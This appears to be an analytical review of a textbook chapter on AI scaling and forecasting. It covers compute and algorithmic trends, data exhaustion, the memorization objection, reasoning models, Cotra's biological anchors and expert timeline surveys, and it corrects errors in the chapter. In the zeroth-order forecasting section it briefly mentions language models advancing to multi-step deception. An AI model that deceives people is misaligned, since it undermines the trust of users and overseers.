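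The summary also estimates that the compute required for a given level of performance halves every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The chapter's appendix puts growth in training compute at 4.2-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates imply that algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth, with a range of 29% to 54% across the confidence interval.

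Dividing progress into fixed shares for algorithms and scale is also misleading, because the two depend on each other. The same summary attributes 91% of efficiency gains, extrapolated to the largest models of 2025, to two changes: the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data. It describes these gains as dependent on scale, so someone training small models would have gained much less.

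Even a perfectly measured split wouldn't settle the argument, because it describes what drove past gains, while the strong hypothesis is about whether scale alone can produce the remaining gains. Grey and Segerie partly concede this when they use the same 35% to support the weak hypothesis.

The appendix on trends contains an arithmetic mistake on the same subject. It says that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell by a factor of 40 by 2021, and that this is a threefold reduction each year. A 40-fold reduction over nine years is about 1.5-fold per year. A threefold reduction each year would have reduced the compute needed almost 20,000-fold.

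### Running out of text

Chinchilla's law makes data a possible bottleneck. DeepMind estimates that making the best use of 10 trillion parameters would require training on 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

The chapter gives conflicting dates for when training text will run out. The main text says language models will probably exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, citing a 2024 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues. The appendix gives 2024 for professionally edited text, before 2026 for high-quality text, 2030 to 2050 for low-quality text, and a median date of 2040 for all text on the internet. The appendix relies on older projections from Epoch AI, so the main text is the better source. Both sets of dates assume that developers don't learn to get more out of each token, and neither accounts for synthetic data or video.

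### Pre-training in 2026

The appendix's earliest dates have passed, and pre-training progress has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures in a report for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 per year.

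Scaling laws suggest the opposite, that loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, multiplying compute by ten removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.02. The same pattern should hold for OpenAI's code, though these exact numbers don't apply to it.

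So something else probably changed, and it may have been the algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead attributes the change to OpenAI failing to scale up pre-training for two years, then combining two years of research in one model around March 2026. If so, the sudden change shows one company catching up, and the steep trend may not last. OpenAI's data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither supports the idea that developers only had to make the same models bigger.

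Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of AI capabilities show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pre-training loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

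### The memorization objection

The best-known argument against strong scaling is that language models store and recombine patterns without learning the general methods behind them. François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence emphasizes efficient learning, is the argument's main advocate in the chapter.

Grey and Segerie give the example of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They quote Chollet as saying that models can solve the cipher with a shift of 3 or 5 but fail with 13, because the models memorized particular solutions. Someone who understands the method can use any shift. But 13 is a strange choice, because internet users have long used that shift, called ROT13, to hide spoilers, so a model that had memorized common cases should do well on it. A rare shift, such as 9 or 17, would be a better test.

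Their other example is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns in training that A is B often can't answer when asked what B is, though models can usually do this if the prompt states that A is B. The Atlas calls the curse a failure of "reverse causal inference", but it has nothing to do with causes.

The strongest version of the objection doesn't depend on either example. More training data makes more problems familiar, so scores would rise whether a model had learned a method or only many separate cases. If the model has learned only cases, it will keep failing on problems unlike those in its training data, and those problems matter most for scientific research.

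In *Discussion on LLMs*, another of the chapter's appendices, Grey and Segerie reply that memorizing and understanding are two ends of a spectrum. They cite work by Anthropic in which a small network memorized its examples when it had few, but began to learn general features when it had more. Another small model, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. But GPT-2 seems to store many facts in something like a lookup table. These findings are a good answer to the claim that models only memorize, but they don't show how far models' understanding extends.

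### Reasoning models and new proofs

Evidence from after November 2024 is more useful. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, so a scaling law for pre-training would have predicted almost no difference in capability. But GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

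Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived on three of its four measures, but not on WeirdML. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

The AI proofs of 2026 are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the memorization objection. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and completed a proof on its third day of work. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the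 result twice.

No model could have memorized a proof that nobody had written. Even if a model found it by recombining known techniques, human mathematicians do much of their work that way too, so this wouldn't imply that models can't make discoveries. Chollet's point about efficiency still holds, since these models train on far more text than any person could read. The proofs are also weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, because they come from a field where a computer can catch every mistake.

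These results favor the Atlas's weak hypothesis and its third possibility, scaffolding, over the plain strong scaling hypothesis. The models are very large, but they also needed a new kind of training, and the proof came from a system that could work for days. The results fit Gwern's weak hypothesis least, since nobody had to rebuild a brain module by module.

Supporters of strong scaling can reasonably reply that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Reinforcement learning is also a general method that improves with compute, the kind Sutton would recommend. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised its score on a high-school mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. If strong scaling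 includes this second stage of training, as DeepMind's safety team assumed, it differs little from the Atlas's weak hypothesis. Nobody has tested the stricter version by training a model of comparable ability through prediction alone.

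## How does the chapter forecast transformative AI, and how have the forecasts fared?

In the section *Forecasting*, Grey and Segerie use the trends in compute, data and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. They advise readers to forecast its ingredients separately and then combine the results, rather than guess the year directly. Most of their methods come from Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has taught forecasting.

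### Past cases, trends and mixtures

Zeroth-order forecasting assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. In Grey and Segerie's version, a forecaster finds three to five similar cases and averages them. To estimate how soon a safe AI technology might become dangerous, they suggest looking at how long it took language models to get from basic text to multi-step deception, nuclear technology to get from peaceful to military use, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread beyond the lab. They conclude that danger often follows a breakthrough by two to five years, but they give no durations for the three cases, so readers can't check the average. The nuclear example also reverses the order of events, since the United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945 and the first nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s.

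First-order forecasting extends a trend. Grey and Segerie report that training compute has grown 4.2-fold per year since 2010, while chips have become about 1.35 times faster each year. At these rates, compute would grow about 1,300-fold over five years, but each chip would be only 4.5 times faster. Developers would have to make up the remaining factor of about 290 with more chips and longer training runs, which require more money and electricity. Grey and Segerie therefore warn that such trends can't continue forever. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) still starts from trend extrapolation and combines it with an investigation of what has caused the growth.

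When two methods disagree, a forecaster can combine them in a mixture, which gives each method a share of the total probability. Grey and Segerie's example gets this wrong. Past cases suggest three to four years between major breakthroughs, compute trends suggest one and a half to two, and they write that a combined model might predict two to three. An equal mixture would put half the probability between 1.5 and 2 years, half between 3 and 4, and none between 2 and 3. The average is about 2.6 years, which is outside both ranges. Even if each range covers only the middle 80% of its method's probability, the mixture can put at most 10% between 2 and 3 years. Someone who planned for two to three years would probably be too late or too early.

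### The benchmark that surprised forecasters

Grey and Segerie's main evidence that people underestimate AI comes from MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, but they mistakenly attribute the numbers to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. It reached 68%, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

Steinhardt (2022) gives the correct figures in *AI Forecasting*. His group set up a contest that paid professional forecasters for accurate predictions. The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, a gain of about 6 points, but the result was 50.3%, a gain of about 43. These figures support Grey and Segerie's point much better than their own version does. Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate prediction, and 50.3% was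 around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

However, the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts were due, so the miss would have been smaller a day earlier. Progress was also slower than forecasters expected on another of the contest's tests, which measured how well image-recognition models resist deliberately misleading pictures.

Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. Steinhardt registered predictions for the following year and reviewed them in a 2023 follow-up, also called *AI Forecasting*. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that forecasters expected that within a year AI would close most of the gap to the best human scores on a research engineering test. So it would be unsafe to assume that forecasters are always too cautious.

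### Biological anchors

The chapter's most ambitious forecasting method comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a comparable system.

She started with the brain's speed, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second. For four of her six anchors, she then estimated training compute with a formula that amounts to

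training compute = F × H × N

where F is the compute per subjective second, H the effective horizon in subjective seconds, and N the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. The effective horizon, as Epoch AI explains it, is how much data a developer needs to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This might take seconds for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra's medium horizon is about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. Her median for that anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, therefore implies about 10¹⁴ examples.

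The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on the computation that brains have done, rather than on the formula. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, each with a tiny worm's nervous system doing 10⁴ FLOP per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor uses the formula, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

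The table compares her medians and weights with those in the chapter's appendix on biological anchors, *Forecasting*.

| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Appendix median (FLOP) | Appendix weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one brain | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | **20%** | 10³² | **15%** |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 10³⁴ | 30% |
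| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | **15%** | 10³⁷ | **20%** |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The appendix swaps the short- and long-horizon weights, which it takes from a 2022 summary by Anson Ho. The swap doesn't affect the dates in the chapter, which come from Cotra's own model, but rerunning the model with the appendix's weights would give later dates. Both sets of weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century.

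### Working the lifetime anchor

The appendix gives the lifetime anchor as 10²⁷ operations, more than 10,000 times what its explanation implies. The explanation assumes 86 billion neurons, each performing 1,000 operations per second. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that comes to about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 8.7 × 10²² over the 32 years that the main text allows for growing up.

Cotra's report explains the gap. She estimated that the human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about 12 times the appendix's figure, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). She then multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, because human-made devices usually take far more energy to produce than their natural counterparts, babies may be born with useful knowledge, and AI models already needed much more experience than people. GPT-3, for example, had trained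 on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. This gives the appendix's 10²⁷ FLOP, and all but 10²⁴ of that comes from Cotra's judgment about machines.

Cotra reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP or slightly more were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. So she removed or reduced the probability of anything below 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised her median by another factor of ten, to a final 10²⁸ FLOP.

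### From compute to dates

Cotra forecast three trends to turn an estimate of the compute required into a year. In the chapter's summary, better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these trends make training about 2.5 times more affordable each year, so a millionfold gap takes about 15 years to close.

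Grey and Segerie report the result as a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky gave these figures in his plain-language summary in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Cotra's own median was 2050. Her estimates for 2036 were 18% as a best guess, 2% on conservative assumptions and 45% on aggressive ones, according to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*. This wide range shows how uncertain the best guess is. She had warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux".

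The chapter also includes Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast from *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), which gives about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved ten years closer in two years because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training on short horizons, and seen faster progress than she expected.

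### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is Cotra's best-known critic. Grey and Segerie first mention his use of Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 median was exactly 30 years away. But this is weak evidence against her, because it doesn't show a mistake in her calculation, and her 2022 median was only 18 years away.

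Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what a machine needs, since the two may use completely different algorithms. He also doubted that algorithms improve at a slow, steady rate. A review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reproduced as *Bio Anchors*, quotes Yudkowsky's example of playing professional-level Go with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. AlphaGo appeared about a decade later, so this should have worked if better algorithms halve the computing power needed every 2.5 to 3.3 years. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers, and 16 times the computing power wouldn't have made up for that.

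Karnofsky replied on his blog, Cold Takes, that biological anchors are meant to bound timelines, not pinpoint them. If brute-force training becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer method would only bring transformative AI sooner. This is a good answer to the objection about new algorithms, but it is less convincing as a description of how people used the report, since Karnofsky also wrote that his own best guesses were similar to its results. Transformative AI could also arrive later than the bound because, as Karnofsky acknowledged, developers might be able to afford the compute but have no way to give a model millions of tries at something like scientific research.

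### Which inputs held up

Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox, who had compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts for spending and the price of compute were close to what happened, which is impressive for predictions made before the data center boom. But they did not account for developers running training for longer.

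The forecasts underestimated algorithmic progress most. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% per year, but it improved by about 200%, or threefold, close to the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that other research on language models has found. Including hardware and spending, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Closing a millionfold gap in effective compute would take almost 11 years at the expected rate and about 6 at the actual rate. By these numbers, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the difference between expected and actual growth on a logarithmic scale.

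Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% per year. She then lowered the estimate because nobody could yet optimize directly for a transformative task. Even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. She had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

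When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one parameter caused the error. The corrected inputs are good evidence that Cotra's dates were too late, but they can't confirm 2030, because AGI hasn't arrived. Agreement with other current forecasts proves little, since the forecasters have all seen the same recent progress. One reader in the discussion of the review on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A model with that many adjustable parts can produce a wide range of dates.

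Alexander is less convincing when he says that METR's time horizons rule out the short-horizon anchor. METR measures the length of tasks that a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience each training example has to cover. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can do a day's programming is, if anything, evidence that training with short horizons can achieve more than she assumed.

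In his review, Alexander sees no change since 2020 as radical as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and his Go example challenged the assumption that failed. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the whole model depended on continued improvements in hardware. Hardware turned out not to be the problem, though he did warn in passing about the forecast for algorithms.

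Using skilled forecasters' inputs wouldn't have corrected Cotra's model. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters expected the required compute to halve every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra expected but still only a 54% efficiency gain per year. They were more cautious about other inputs, and using their forecasts lowered the chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

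### Expert surveys and current forecasts

The chapter's appendix on expert views, CeSIA's *Expert Opinions*, reports that a 2024 survey put human-level machine intelligence at 2049. The research group AI Impacts ran that survey in October 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, but its published median is 2047. The question was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and the median answer was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same ability, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled date in mind.

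CeSIA also quotes forecasts from the site Metaculus, which put "weakly general" AI in 2027 and general AI in 2032. The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a few tests, including an exam and a video game. The stronger one adds harder tests, such as assembling a complicated model car. CeSIA describes Metaculus as a prediction market, but its users submit probabilities and don't trade shares. CeSIA's argument that the chance of profit makes prediction markets accurate therefore doesn't apply to it.

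Most newer forecasts predict earlier dates and define the event more specifically. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026 the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys experts and the public every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, rather than predicting a single date.

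| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A transformative model becomes affordable to train | 2050 (2055 in the chapter) |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (2049 in the chapter) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Metaculus, as quoted in the chapter | Weakly general AI; general AI | 2027; 2032 |
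| Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which makes the chapter's date of 2055 look too late and its date of 2040 fairly cautious. In 2010 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used estimates of compute to predict human-level AI by 2028. Grey and Segerie mention his prediction only in the appendix on trends, *Forecasting*, but it is closer to today's forecasts than Cotra's 2020 median is.

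The dates differ partly because they are for different events. Transformative AI means a change in society, and an AI that can do most office jobs has to spread through the economy before it causes one. Alexander's starting estimate is that this spread takes ten years. Adding that to his 2034 median gives a date in the mid-2040s, slightly later than the median for transformative AI that Cotra gave in 2022.
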